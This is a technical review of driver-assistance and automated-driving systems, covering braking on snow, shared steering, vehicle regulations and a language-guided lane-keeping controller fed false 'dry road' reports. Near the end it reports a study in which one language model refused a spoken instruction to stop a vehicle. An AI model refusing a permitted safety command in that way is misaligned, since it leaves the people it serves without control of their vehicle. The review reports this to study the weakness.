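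At 8 m/s (29 km/h), a car with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds is 9.6 m from the obstacle. If the brakes act at once, the car stops in 3.3 m on a road with μ = 1. At μ = 0.3, a typical value for snow, it needs 10.9 m and hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. If braking starts at 1.9 seconds instead, the car has 15.2 m and stops more than 4 m before the obstacle.

Researchers used these settings in a driving simulator to see whether drivers would accept the earlier braking. The 96 participants, half of them women, were aged 20 to 75. Each drove towards a stationary car three times: on a dry summer road with the conventional system, on a snowy road with the same system, and on the snowy road with an adaptive system that started to brake at 1.9 seconds. The researchers told them not to react and to judge the braking afterwards.

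| Drivers' verdict | Conventional, dry road | Conventional, snow | Adaptive, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| It braked too late | 54% | 99% | 34% |
| Its deceleration was appropriate | 73% | 18% | 88% |
| It was useful | 88% | 36% | 92% |

Participants also trusted the adaptive system more on snow and felt safer with it. Women felt less safe than men while either system was braking, but age made no significant difference.

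The first row suggests that carmakers may be too worried about braking early. More than half of the drivers thought the conventional system braked too late even on the dry road. But they knew the car was about to brake, and nobody was driving close behind them.

A bigger limitation is that the participants could see the snow. Their judgment of the road matched the car's estimate, so earlier braking seemed sensible. The experiment provides no evidence about drivers who mistake ice for dry asphalt. To them, the same braking would look like a malfunction, and they might switch the system off.

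The adaptive system also did not have to estimate friction, because the simulator's software sets it. The right moment to brake depends heavily on friction. On ice with μ = 0.1, a car needs 33 m to stop from 8 m/s, so it must start braking when it is about 4.1 seconds from the obstacle at that speed. With the 1.9-second setting, it would still hit the obstacle at 21 km/h.

If a driver's report could change the setting, a false "it is dry" on the snowy road would delay the start of braking from 1.9 to 1.2 seconds before the expected collision and turn a safe stop into a crash. A false "it is icy" on a dry road would make the car brake too soon, which is annoying and carries some risk of a rear-end collision. There is therefore a good case for letting a driver's report make emergency braking start earlier but never later.

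### Whether driver and car can cover for each other

Stability control and emergency braking intervene briefly, then return control to the driver. In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied arrangements in which a person and an automated system shared the steering for a whole drive, and neither could detect every hazard.

Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle along an 850 m track with ten obstacles on its centreline. The speed was fixed at 10 m/s, and obstacles appeared 40 m ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid them. On every run, two obstacles chosen at random were invisible to the driver and two others were invisible to the automation. The participants knew this, but not where the hidden obstacles would be.

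An obstacle the driver cannot see is a reasonable stand-in for black ice. In both cases, the driver sees nothing wrong with the road and has to decide how to interpret a car that is acting as if there were a hazard.

Each participant drove under three sharing schemes, with three runs of each:

- In Autopilot, the automation steered, and the driver could take over by pressing a button on the wheel.
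- In Active Safety, the driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision.
- In Haptic Shared Control, a motor turned the steering wheel, and the driver could overpower it by gripping harder or give way by relaxing.

When the participants or the automation drove alone, they hit every obstacle that was invisible to them and none of the others. The collision counts under the three schemes were as follows.

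| Scheme | Obstacle hidden from the driver | Obstacle hidden from the automation | Obstacle visible to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 5 of 198 |
| Active Safety | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 3 of 198 |
| Haptic Shared Control | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 198 |

All three did far better than either party alone. The one poor result was under Active Safety, where drivers hit 29% of the hidden obstacles. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that when the automation steered around something the driver could not see, the driver was often unwilling to let go of the wheel and then hit the obstacle or swerved around it late.

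Those drivers knew that some obstacles were invisible. The researchers had also set the steering controller's gains higher under Active Safety than in the other two schemes, so that it could take control of the steering from the driver. The automation formally had the final say, but in practice the driver often did, because he was already steering when the disagreement began.

Under Autopilot, the car was already steering, and most drivers let it avoid the obstacles they could not see. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers needed time to realise that the car would not react and to press the button. They avoided all but one of these obstacles, but they left the centreline later, on average 8.3 m before the obstacle compared with 11.0 m under Active Safety, and they swerved more widely.

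With the shared wheel, the driver could feel what the automation was about to do before one had to override the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues credit this gradual exchange for Haptic Shared Control's best overall results. But the choice of scheme had no significant effect on collisions overall, though Active Safety was significantly worse than the other two schemes when obstacles were hidden from the driver. The difference between Haptic Shared Control and Autopilot, three collisions against four, is too small to show that either works better.

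Sharing control also caused some collisions. Drivers and automation together hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both could detect, whereas neither had hit any of those when driving alone. Whether an assistant is worth having therefore depends on how often the driver misses a hazard. If the automation detects everything and these rates hold, Active Safety reduces collisions when the driver misses more than about one hazard in 48. For Haptic Shared Control the threshold is one in 190, though this estimate is based on a single collision and is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Heinijoki's drivers missed slippery roads far more often than either threshold.

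The results may not transfer well to ice. A vehicle passes an obstacle in a second or two, but an icy stretch can last for kilometres, and a driver who will not give up the wheel for two seconds is unlikely to give it up for ten minutes. Neither party could change the vehicle's speed in the simulator, whereas slowing down is the main remedy on ice. Participants were also much more alert to hidden hazards than an ordinary driver would be, because one hazard in five was hidden from each party.

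Bhardwaj and colleagues add that the struggle over the wheel would be very different in a car with steer-by-wire, where no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. The automation could then steer around the obstacle without moving the wheel in the driver's hands. This would let the automation override the driver, who would have even less idea why the car had swerved.

### What the rules govern

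American rules have required stability control on certain light vehicles built since September 2011 (Webb, 2025, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*). FMVSS 126 allows manufacturers to fit a switch that turns it off, but a lamp in front of the driver must stay lit while the system is off.

The standard limits how long the driver's choice lasts. Each time someone starts the car, the system must return to the manufacturer's default mode, even if the mode the driver had selected, such as a snow mode, met all the performance requirements.

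The requirement to switch stability control back on applies when the car restarts, regardless of road conditions. A driver who switches the system off in a dry valley at noon can arrive at an icy pass in the evening with it still off and the warning lamp still lit. If he stops for petrol on the way, restarting the car turns the system back on.

Two exceptions apply to four-wheel-drive vehicles. If the driver left the vehicle in a low-range setting for slow off-road driving, it may restart in that setting without the default stability control. It may also restart in a setting that locks the front and rear axles together for faster driving on packed snow, sand or dirt, but only if it still meets both yaw-rate limits.

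This second exception is the closest the standard comes to covering a driver's report of the road surface. A driver who selects the snow setting in effect tells the vehicle that the road is snowy, and the vehicle may stay in that setting the next morning, even if the snow has gone. But the manufacturer must ensure that the car resists spinning in that setting, so a driver who forgets to change it back on a dry road keeps most of the protection.

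Carmakers have a good deal of freedom within these limits. General Motors asked in 2007 whether one control could first turn off traction control, then switch stability control to a "sport" mode, then turn everything off. NHTSA (2007), the US road-safety regulator, replied that the standard permits such controls, as long as the system returns to its default the next time the car starts.

FMVSS 126 specifies what must happen when a driver turns the wheel, presses the off switch or selects a mode. None of its requirements depend on whether the driver is right about the road. A manufacturer that wanted to compare a driver's selection of snow mode with the wheel sensor readings would have to write its own rule for when they disagree.

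On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted identical requirements for automated driving systems under two treaties. The requirements do not cover systems that merely assist a driver, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 treaty, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

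The version under the older treaty, from 1958, is still a draft. The UN Secretary-General received it on 28 July 2026 as draft Regulation 185, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). So the earliest it can take effect is late January 2027.

According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after it goes on sale. The vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

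None of these duties covers what a passenger says about the road. While the system is doing all the steering and braking, a passenger's report that the road is dry is not a control input either, so the manufacturer has to decide what to do with it. The comparison with a competent driver gives some guidance. Competent drivers listen when a passenger points out ice, but if the car has just slid, they don't speed up just because a passenger thinks the road is dry. If a passenger's report leads the vehicle to speed up, the stored data should include the report, because investigators would otherwise find it hard to explain a crash that followed.

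Separate UN regulations apply where a person still drives or must be ready to take over, including Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and Regulation 171 on driver assistance. The Council of the EU listed both among the regulations the forum might amend at its June session, so versions of their override clauses from before that session may be out of date.

American regulators are also adapting their standards to automated vehicles, but so far they have not addressed how such a vehicle should drive on a given road. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the proposal does not cover whether an automated vehicle brakes appropriately in a particular situation. A vehicle could therefore meet the proposed brake standard and still approach an icy bend at a speed suited to a dry one. A separate standard may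 cover braking decisions later. In another summary, Sidley lists FMVSS 126 among the standards that the regulator plans to update.

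## A lane-keeping controller told that an icy road is dry: how it works

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete rule for weighing a driver's view of the road against measured friction. (This is not the Wang whose formula for blending two inputs appeared earlier.) The paper describes a simulated car that keeps its lane on a road of unknown friction. A person tells the car in ordinary language how to drive and what the road is like, and may be wrong about the road. Wang and colleagues presented a revised version at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference in June 2026.

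Lane keeping depends on friction because the car needs grip to turn through bends. In the driving experiments with *VLM-CASE*, two controllers that did not adapt to the surface kept their lane on every dry and wet run, but on snow each completed only 6 of 18 runs. They held their speed into the curves and slid out at every speed above the lowest one tested on each map. The controller that used a lower friction value for snow slowed down in the curves and completed all 18 runs. A lane-keeping system that accepts a false report that the road is dry is in the same position as the two controllers that did not adapt.

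The design has two loops. The slow loop runs once before each simulated drive and uses a large language model to convert the person's words into settings. The fast loop runs five times a second during the drive, without a language model. It updates the friction estimate and calculates the steering and acceleration.

### From a sentence to four numbers

Before the first drive, the language model receives the person's words and a fixed set of instructions, called the opening prompt. It must reply with four numbers, each from a short list.

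| Symbol | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| e_max | Largest permitted distance from the lane centre, in metres | 3, 5, 10 |
| m₀ | Prior mean of μ | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 |
| σ₀ | Standard deviation of the prior | 0.05, 0.3 |
| s | Standard deviation of the measurement noise | 0.05, 0.3 |

That makes 36 possible settings. The model also has to write down what it assumed about the road and the driving style, and why.

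The short lists limit the damage a language model can do. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues let language models write the formula that defines the safe part of the lane. Its value should be zero or positive wherever the car is safe. One of the four printed examples is exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, where e is the distance from the lane centre. This is zero on the centreline and negative everywhere else, so a car one centimetre off the centreline would count as unsafe. The formula still meets the prompt's three conditions, which apply only at the centreline and the two edges. It may be a misprint, since subtracting 0.37 instead of 1 would put the boundary at e_max.

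Preferences enter the controller through the permitted lane error, e_max. To keep them separate from surface reports, the model may change e_max only if the person explicitly asks for something that affects it, so it should not change e_max in response to a remark that the road is dry.

But the allowed limits are very wide. In a 3.5 m lane, the 1.55 m wide simulated car has just under a metre to spare on each side. At 3 m off centre it has already left its lane, and at 10 m it is probably in a ditch or among oncoming traffic. The person cannot lower the required probability of staying within the limit, but a request for bold driving can widen the limit so much that meeting that probability does little to keep the car in its lane.

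The surface report sets m₀ to 0.9 for "dry", 0.3 for "icy" and 0.5 for roads in between. The lowest value is well above the 0.1 to 0.2 reported for black ice and hard ice, so even a driver who correctly reports black ice may start the controller with a grip estimate three times the real value.

The driver's wording sets σ₀. If he hedges ("probably dry"), the model picks the kind of road he considers most likely and should use the wide prior, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If he says flatly "it is dry", the prior has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If μ is actually 0.35, it lies 11 standard deviations below that mean, where a normal distribution has almost no probability.

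Wang and colleagues use the speaker's confidence as a measure of reliability. That is reasonable for many subjects but risky for ice, because a driver who mistakes black ice for asphalt has no reason to hedge. It would be safer to set the standard deviation from the error rates of drivers in general. With the 7.3% chance of ice that remained after one "dry" report in the earlier example, and the prompt's values of 0.9 for dry roads and 0.3 for ice, it comes to about 0.16, three times the value a confident driver's report gets here.

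### A starting belief, never a measurement

The controller uses the driver's statement that the road is dry only once, as its prior for the coming drive, and never as a reading. Saying "dry" seven times in a minute therefore has the same effect on the estimate as saying it once. Every friction reading moves the estimate away from the driver's mistaken report.

*QuickLAP* (2025) learns driving preferences from a person who corrects the car's path and explains the correction in words. The words shape both the prior and the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that represents new evidence. This suits *QuickLAP* because it estimates what the person wants, and the person is the authority on that. If the same method were used to estimate friction, the driver's words could count against the tyre measurements each time he said the road was dry.

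Keeping the driver's words out of the fast loop also has a drawback. If a driver sees a frosted bridge 200 m ahead and reports it, the report does not affect the controller until the next drive.

The driver's words can also change s, the assumed measurement noise, and with it the weight of every reading. According to the opening prompt, the model should increase s when it is unsure whether the estimator is good. A driver who says the road is dry and the sensors are unreliable may therefore get a narrow prior at 0.9 and readings with 1/36 of their usual weight.

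The follow-up prompt, which the model receives between drives, is stricter. The model must keep s at 0.05 unless the person explicitly mentions a sensing or visibility problem, such as fog, rain, snow, glare, low light or a sensor fault. Most of this list makes little sense for an estimate based on tyre slip. Fog and glare can blind a camera, but they do not affect the wheel-speed sensors. Rain and snow are worse examples because they make a slippery road more likely. A driver who says "it's snowing a little, but the road is dry" has given a reason to doubt his report, yet under this rule the controller would take longer to correct it.

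### What changes after the first drive

For each drive, the software logs the car's path, how safe it was, and the final friction posterior. The follow-up prompt contains this record, the person's latest comment, and a request for four new numbers. It also includes the instruction "You should try to trust the estimator."

Normally the model has to keep σ₀ at 0.05 and set m₀ to the listed value nearest the last friction estimate, so an estimate of 0.35 gives an m₀ of 0.3. The model may set σ₀ to 0.3 and choose a different m₀ only if the person hedges about the road or says something that contradicts the measurements. It must then explain the uncertainty.

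Suppose the first drive ended with an estimate of 0.35 and the driver again says flatly that the road is dry. Under these rules, the model should use the wide prior, not the narrow one at 0.9, because his statement contradicts the record. The prompt does not specify which mean to use with the wide prior. If the model returns to 0.9, the first precise reading will remove nearly all of the error because the prior is wide. If it stays at 0.3, there is little error to remove.

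The rule also works when the driver is right. The record describes the road during the last drive, and the ice may have melted since. A narrow prior at 0.3 would then keep the car slow for longer than necessary. The first few readings override a wide prior, whether the driver or the record is wrong.

The rule has no reliable way to notice the contradiction. A language model has to spot it by comparing a sentence with a table of numbers, and it does so only after the drive. The fast loop could detect it by arithmetic on the first step, but the friction update doesn't include a test for it. With a narrow prior at 0.9 and a noise of 0.05, a reading of 0.35 is 7.8 standard deviations from what the prior predicts, which a simple threshold would catch.

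The system also doesn't track how often the driver has been wrong. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the model receives all earlier instructions and logs, but the published prompt has slots only for the last drive's data and the driver's feedback. A driver who has called five icy roads dry would get the same four numbers for the same sentence as one who has never made a mistake, unless the model happened to take the history into account.

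### The fast loop

During the drive, the controller repeats the same cycle every 0.2 seconds:

1. It takes a friction reading and updates the estimate, using the precision-weighted average introduced earlier.
2. It computes the probability that the car will stay within e_max of the lane centre over the coming seconds, given the current belief about μ.
3. It selects a change in steering angle and a change in drive or brake torque, and considers only changes that satisfy the safety certificate.
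4. It applies them, and the car moves on.

Updating the estimate lets the car drive quickly on good roads. In one comparison, a version that started from a cautious prior and never updated it also stayed in its lane in all 30 simulated drives, but it drove slowly on every surface.

The simulated car weighs 1,430 kg, starts at 20 km/h and has tyres whose force levels off at high slip. The controller chooses between the permitted actions using model predictive control. It simulates the car a short way ahead under different inputs and picks the plan with the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading error and its deviation from a reference speed. A speed error of 1 m/s adds as much to the penalty as being 22 cm off the centreline.

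The main tests used plans of ten steps, or two seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers only 22 m in that time, so it can enter a bend too fast to get round. A longer plan would help but takes more computing at every step. Wang and colleagues keep the plan short and use the safety certificate to look further ahead. In one set of their simulations, the certificate covered 7.5 seconds, or 83 m at the same speed.

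### The safety certificate

A simpler safeguard, requiring each step to be safe with high probability, would be insufficient because small risks add up. Wang and Nakahira explained this with other colleagues in an earlier paper, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024). If each 0.2-second step is 99.9% safe and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through a minute (300 steps) safely is only 74%.

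The certificate therefore applies to a long-term probability. Let Ψₖ be the chance, computed at step k, that the car stays within e_max for the whole horizon if a fixed standard controller does the driving. The computation averages over the current belief about μ, so if the belief is 0.9 ± 0.05, Ψₖ is the chance of staying in lane on a road with about that much grip. An action is acceptable if it satisfies

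(E[Ψₖ₊₁] − Ψₖ) / Δt ≥ −γ(Ψₖ − (1 − ε))

On the left is the rate at which the action would change the safety probability. E[Ψₖ₊₁] is the value expected one step later, with the updated belief about friction, and Δt is the length of a step. On the right, ε is the tolerated risk, so 1 − ε is the required probability, and Ψₖ − (1 − ε) is the margin above it. The function γ controls how quickly the car may use up that margin. In one set of simulations, Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and the simplest choice, γ(q) = q. (They also recommend γ(q) = aq with a below 1. That violates their own requirement that γ(q) ≤ q when q is negative, but the proof needs the requirement only for q of zero or more.)

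With these choices and steps of 0.2 seconds, suppose Ψₖ is 0.99. This is 0.09 above the limit, and the action may use up at most a fifth of that margin in one step, so the expected value after the step must be at least 0.972. The permitted drop shrinks with the margin, so the car must approach the limit more and more slowly. If Ψₖ is already below the limit, at 0.80, the right-hand side is positive and the action must raise the expected value to at least 0.82.

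The controller cannot calculate Ψₖ exactly, so one of Wang and colleagues' methods estimates it by simulating 100 possible futures and counting those in which the car stays in its lane. If the count is 90, the standard error of the estimate is 0.03, a third of the 0.09 margin in the example.

### Theorem 2 and its starting condition

The formal guarantee is Theorem 2 of the paper. It has a starting condition:

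Ψ₀ > 1 − ε

The computed safety probability must exceed the required one before the drive begins. If it does, and if every action satisfies the certificate, then at every later step

E[Ψₖ] ≥ 1 − ε

The proof bounds the expected margin after each step. With γ(q) = q, the certificate ensures that this margin is at least (1 − Δt) times the margin before the step. Here that factor is 0.8, and repeatedly multiplying a positive number by 0.8 makes it smaller but never negative.

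The starting condition is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues tried all 36 settings on icy, wet and dry roads, and classed only 37 of the 108 combinations as feasible. In the other 71, none of the three controllers they compared reached a safety probability of 0.3, which they attribute to starts that were not safe enough.

The guarantee is also an average over all the ways a drive could go. It would hold if nine drives in ten were safe and the tenth was certain to fail. And 90% over 7.5 seconds is a low standard for a road car. If a car had a 10% chance of failing in each of the eight such periods in a minute, and the risks were independent, it would get through the minute only 43% of the time. A designer can choose a much smaller ε, but that makes the starting condition harder to meet.

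Ψ depends on the controller's belief about friction, which at the start comes from the driver. If a car is approaching an icy bend too fast to get round it, an accurate prior might give a Ψ₀ of 0.4, and the starting condition would fail. A prior of 0.9 ± 0.05 might instead give 0.99, so the condition would appear to be met and the controller would start. The theorem is still true, but it applies to the probability that the controller computes, which matches the car's real chance of staying in its lane only if the belief about friction and the model of the car are both right.

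Correcting the belief can also void the guarantee. When a reading lowers the friction estimate, Ψ falls even if the car has not moved. If Ψ drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the action must raise it by about 17 percentage points in a fifth of a second, because the certificate requires an expected value of at least 0.972 after the step. There may be no steering or braking input that can do this. In that case, the condition required of every action fails and the theorem no longer applies to that drive, though the car can still recover afterwards.

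With a well-calibrated prior, readings raise the computed safety about as much as they lower it over many drives, but after a false report that an icy road is dry, they lower it repeatedly. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the first seconds after a confident mistake, and how long it stays weak depends on the two standard deviations.

### How long a wrong "dry" lasts

Suppose the driver has said "dry", so the prior mean is 0.9, and every reading from the icy road is 0.35. After n readings, the estimate is

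0.35 + 0.55 × W / (W + n), where W = s² / σ₀²

W is the number of readings that the driver's word is worth. The prompts allow four combinations:

| σ₀ (prior) | s (noise) | W | Estimate after 1 reading | Estimate after 10 readings (2 s) | Time to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2 s |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 72 s |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1/36 | 0.365 | 0.35 | 0.2 s |
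| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2 s |

In the second row, which is the dangerous case, the controller needs 360 readings to bring its estimate down to 0.40, and at 80 km/h the car covers 1.6 km in that time. After two seconds the estimate is 0.78, and the cornering-speed formula gives a limit of 100 km/h for a bend with a radius of 100 m, when the real limit is 67 km/h. This case arises when the driver sounds sure about the road and casts doubt on the sensors.

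In the first row, the estimate is soon good enough for most purposes, but its stated uncertainty is too small. After ten readings the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.015, and the true value of 0.35 is still more than three standard deviations away. The estimate comes within two standard deviations of the true value after 30 readings, or six seconds. With the settings in the second row, this takes three and a half minutes. Until then, the safety probability is an average over possible roads that nearly all have more grip than the real one. The wide prior in the third row avoids this problem because the estimate is within a third of a standard deviation of the true value after a single reading.

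These times all assume a new, independent reading every 0.2 seconds. A cruising car that relied on tyre slip could need far longer than two seconds to collect ten such readings.

The paper also describes these numbers inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call 0.05 and 0.3 standard deviations in their text, and the table follows the text, but they describe σ₀ in their prompts as "std^2", which is a variance. If both σ₀ and s are variances, the 72 seconds in the second row become 12. If only σ₀ is a variance, they become 3.6. The first row stays at two seconds if both are variances, because only the ratio of σ₀ to s matters.

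A different shape of prior would help more than any choice among these widths. Theorem 2 does not require a bell curve, so it also covers the two-peaked distribution suggested earlier for a "dry" report. That distribution could put 92.7% of the probability in a peak at 0.9 and 7.3% in a peak at 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the noisy sensor (s = 0.3), one reading of 0.35 would then raise the chance of ice from 7.3% to about 28%, and four such readings, which take 0.8 seconds, would raise it to 97%. After the same four readings, the single narrow bell curve still gives an estimate of about 0.85.

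## The same controller under persistent wrong instructions: results and limits

Wang and colleagues tested the controller on drivers who called an icy road dry, then called it dry again after a drive. The true μ was between 0.3 and 0.4. Five language models converted the drivers' statements into settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two other controllers for comparison.

Both comparison controllers plan a short way ahead and update their friction estimate during the drive, but neither has a safety certificate. Adaptive predictive control uses the latest estimate to predict how the car will move. Barrier-function control adds a constraint that keeps the car's sideways motion within its stable range.

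The table shows the average prior for μ that each language model chose when working with the certificate. The other columns give the share of driving time the car spent within 3 m of the lane centre. Each arrow points from the first run to the second.

| Language model | Prior for μ | Certificate | Adaptive predictive control | Barrier-function control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.82 → 0.58 | 94% → 100% | 23% → 56% | 21% → 63% |
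| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.90 → 0.44 | 95% → 100% | 38% → 65% | 32% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 → 0.56 | 100% → 100% | 78% → 63% | 59% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 → 0.47 | 97% → 100% | 41% → 49% | 35% → 51% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.90 → 0.84 | 98% → 100% | 28% → 62% | 19% → 45% |

With the certificate, the car stayed within 3 m 94 to 100% of the time in the first run and 100% in the second. The figures were 23 to 78% and then 49 to 65% with adaptive predictive control, and 19 to 59% and then 45 to 76% with barrier-function control. The final friction estimates averaged between 0.34 and 0.36 for every model and controller in both runs, so the false reports had practically no effect on them.

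The full table in the paper's appendix mislabels the priors and final estimates as "Lateral" and "Speed", so the cars appear to be travelling at 0.35 m/s. The main text gives the same numbers for three of the models under the correct headings.

### How the language models handled the second "dry"

Between the two runs, each language model received a record of the first drive, including a friction estimate of about 0.35. The average prior then fell to between 0.44 and 0.58 for four of the five models, while DeepSeek-Chat's stayed at 0.84.

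No single reply could contain a prior of 0.58, because the prompt allowed only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The averages therefore conceal a mix of replies, but Wang and colleagues also report a spread for each average, and this is enough to work out the mix. Let a, b and c be the shares of replies that chose 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Then

a + b + c = 1

0.3a + 0.5b + 0.9c = mean

0.09a + 0.25b + 0.81c = mean² + spread²

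For DeepSeek-Chat's second run, the mean is 0.84 and the spread is 0.14. Solving for the shares of replies gives about 85% at 0.9, 15% at 0.5 and practically none at 0.3. After a whole drive on ice, with the measurement in its prompt, the model still set the car up for a dry road about six times in seven.

The others did so less often, about 15% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% for GPT-4o-mini and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five, chose the icy value most often, in about 70% of its replies. These shares are uncertain by a few percentage points because of rounding, and they depend on the published spreads being standard deviations across replies. The first-run figures support that assumption, since 80% of replies at 0.9 and 20% at 0.5 would give exactly GPT-4o-mini's mean of 0.82 and spread of 0.16.

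DeepSeek-Chat's second prior was much lower, at 0.60, with either of the comparison controllers. In those first runs the car was more than 3 m from the lane centre most of the time. The record of the car leaving its lane may have affected the model's reply more than a friction estimate did. That would be a poor basis for correcting a driver, since the correction would come only after the car had left its lane. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite, choosing higher priors after the bad drives than after the good ones.

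The second prior hardly mattered. With the certificate, DeepSeek-Chat's car always stayed within 3 m despite the model's prior of 0.84, and its average distance from the lane centre fell by 0.42 m, more than for any other model. So the improved prior, which Wang and colleagues credit for the smoother second run, can't be the main reason in DeepSeek-Chat's case.

The prior doesn't explain the first run either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat started from the same average of 0.90, yet adaptive predictive control kept the car within 3 m for 78% of the time with one and 28% with the other. Unless chance played a very large part, the models must have differed in their other settings. The permitted lane error, e_max, is a plausible cause. The opening prompt tells the model to change it only if the driver asks but gives no starting value, so each model had to choose one. A limit of 5 m would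 have allowed the car into positions that the researchers counted as unsafe. The assumed measurement noise, which the opening prompt also leaves to the model, is another possible cause.

### Why the certificate did well

All three controllers arrived at the same friction estimate, so the certificate's advantage must come from how the car used that estimate. The two comparison controllers accounted only for the period their plans covered. In a separate test on 30 icy roads, both left the lane with plans of ten steps, or two seconds, but stayed in it with plans of twenty steps. The controller with the certificate kept its safety probability above the required 90% with either plan length, because the certificate covers a longer period than the plan does.

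The comparison controllers' low scores therefore don't measure the damage done by a false report. In a companion experiment on the same kind of road, drivers asked first for aggressive and then for cautious driving, without claiming that the road was dry. The comparison controllers kept the car within 3 m for only 39 to 68% of the time in the aggressive run and 54 to 72% in the cautious one, while the certificate achieved 96 to 100% in both. Isolating the effect of the wrong "dry" would have required a run on the same roads with a driver who correctly called them icy.

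In that companion experiment, every drive began at 20 km/h, and the cars averaged 25 to 31 km/h with the certificate. A request for cautious driving reduced the average speed by 0.4 to 1.5 m/s. At such low speeds, a controller has time to correct its belief before it can do much harm.

But the simulated roads were more slippery than their μ values suggest. Wang and colleagues' tyre formula multiplies μ by a second factor, which is 0.55 for a tyre that barely slips and falls towards 0.35 as the tyre slides faster. If the simulation used the printed values, a road with μ = 0.35 would have had a real friction coefficient of at most 0.19, close to the 0.20 that Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola give for hard ice. The "dry" roads, with μ up to 0.9, would have had at most 0.50, which is lower than for typical wet asphalt.

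With a real friction coefficient of 0.19, a car can take bends with a radius of more than about 16 m at 20 km/h, 37 m at 30 km/h and 260 m at 80 km/h. The low starting speed therefore protected the car at first, when its friction estimate was most likely to be wrong. If a driver said "dry" while already travelling at 80 km/h, the controller would have far less margin for error.

The drivers' wording also helped. Wang and colleagues print about a hundred example statements under "Dry and Unsure", and nearly all express doubt, such as "Looks pretty dry, but can't be sure." Such doubt warrants the wide prior, and one precise reading then removes nearly all of the error, by which time the car would have moved only 1.1 m.

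### What a harder test would include

A driver who is confident but wrong would be a much harder test. If he said "it is dry" without hedging, a car at 30 km/h would travel 17 m before precise readings lowered the estimate to 0.40, or 600 m if the readings were noisy. The experiment provides almost no evidence about what the car would do over that distance.

The results also don't confirm Theorem 2, whose safety probability depends on the controller's own belief about friction. To find out how often a confident wrong prior makes an unsafe start look safe, the researchers would have to compare the probability computed at the start with the share of drives that stayed within the limit. They instead report the share of time within 3 m.

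The safety criterion is also lenient, because a car 2.9 m from the centre of its lane counts as safe even though it has left the lane. The averages from the companion experiment are more reassuring. Cars with the certificate averaged 0.4 to 1.0 m from the lane centre, which is roughly within the lane.

A share of time can also hide how a drive ended. A score of 94% could mean that the car strayed briefly in every drive, or that it drove perfectly in most of them and left the road in a few. The score for a failed drive depends on how long the simulation keeps running after the car leaves the lane. *VLM-CASE* has a clear example on snow, where the controllers that often slid off the road had a smaller average lane error (about 0.05 m) than the controller that completed every run (0.20 m). Their failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane, so their averages came mostly from the easy stretches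 before that.

The simulated controller had another advantage over a real car because it received a reading of μ itself every 0.2 seconds, whether or not the car was braking or cornering hard. On a straight road, a real car's estimate might stay near the driver's "dry" until the car braked or reached a bend, when a wrong estimate is most dangerous.

The test ends after the second run, so it can't show what happens with a driver who is wrong every winter morning. The controller also keeps no running score of the driver's reliability. *C-TRAIL* (2026) includes such a score for a language model. Its planner queries the model about how nearby vehicles relate to one another, compares the answers with the vehicles' observed motion, and lowers the score when they disagree. When the researchers replaced 40% of the answers with random errors, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.43 within six time steps,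 and the planner relied less on the model. A car could similarly score a driver's surface reports against measured friction if it collected enough measurements.

### Newer models, and words that mislead

All five language models are old by October 2026 standards. Choosing four numbers from short lists is a simple task, and a newer model would probably follow the prompt's rules more consistently than DeepSeek-Chat did. None of the 2026 studies of language models in cars repeats this experiment, but several test related weaknesses.

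*DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) also tested two of the five models, using one unsafe prompt for each of 129 risks that a driving assistant might encounter. DeepSeek-Chat refused 19% of the prompts about technical risks, and GPT-4o-mini refused 26%, which suggests that neither is a dependable judge of danger on the road. Refusal is a crude measure, however, because a model can answer some unsafe questions with good advice, and refusing is the wrong response to a mistaken surface report.

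Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested newer models in a system that turns speech directly into vehicle commands. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Some replies arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds. The resulting commands contained consistent errors, and one model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers intended to show that such failures exist and don't estimate how common they would be in everyday driving.

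These findings favour the separation between the slow and fast loops in Wang and colleagues' design, because a delay of several seconds does little harm before a drive and the language model never has to carry out an instruction to stop. The designer would still need default settings for when the model refuses to answer or returns a number that isn't on the list. A wide prior centred on a low μ would be sensible.

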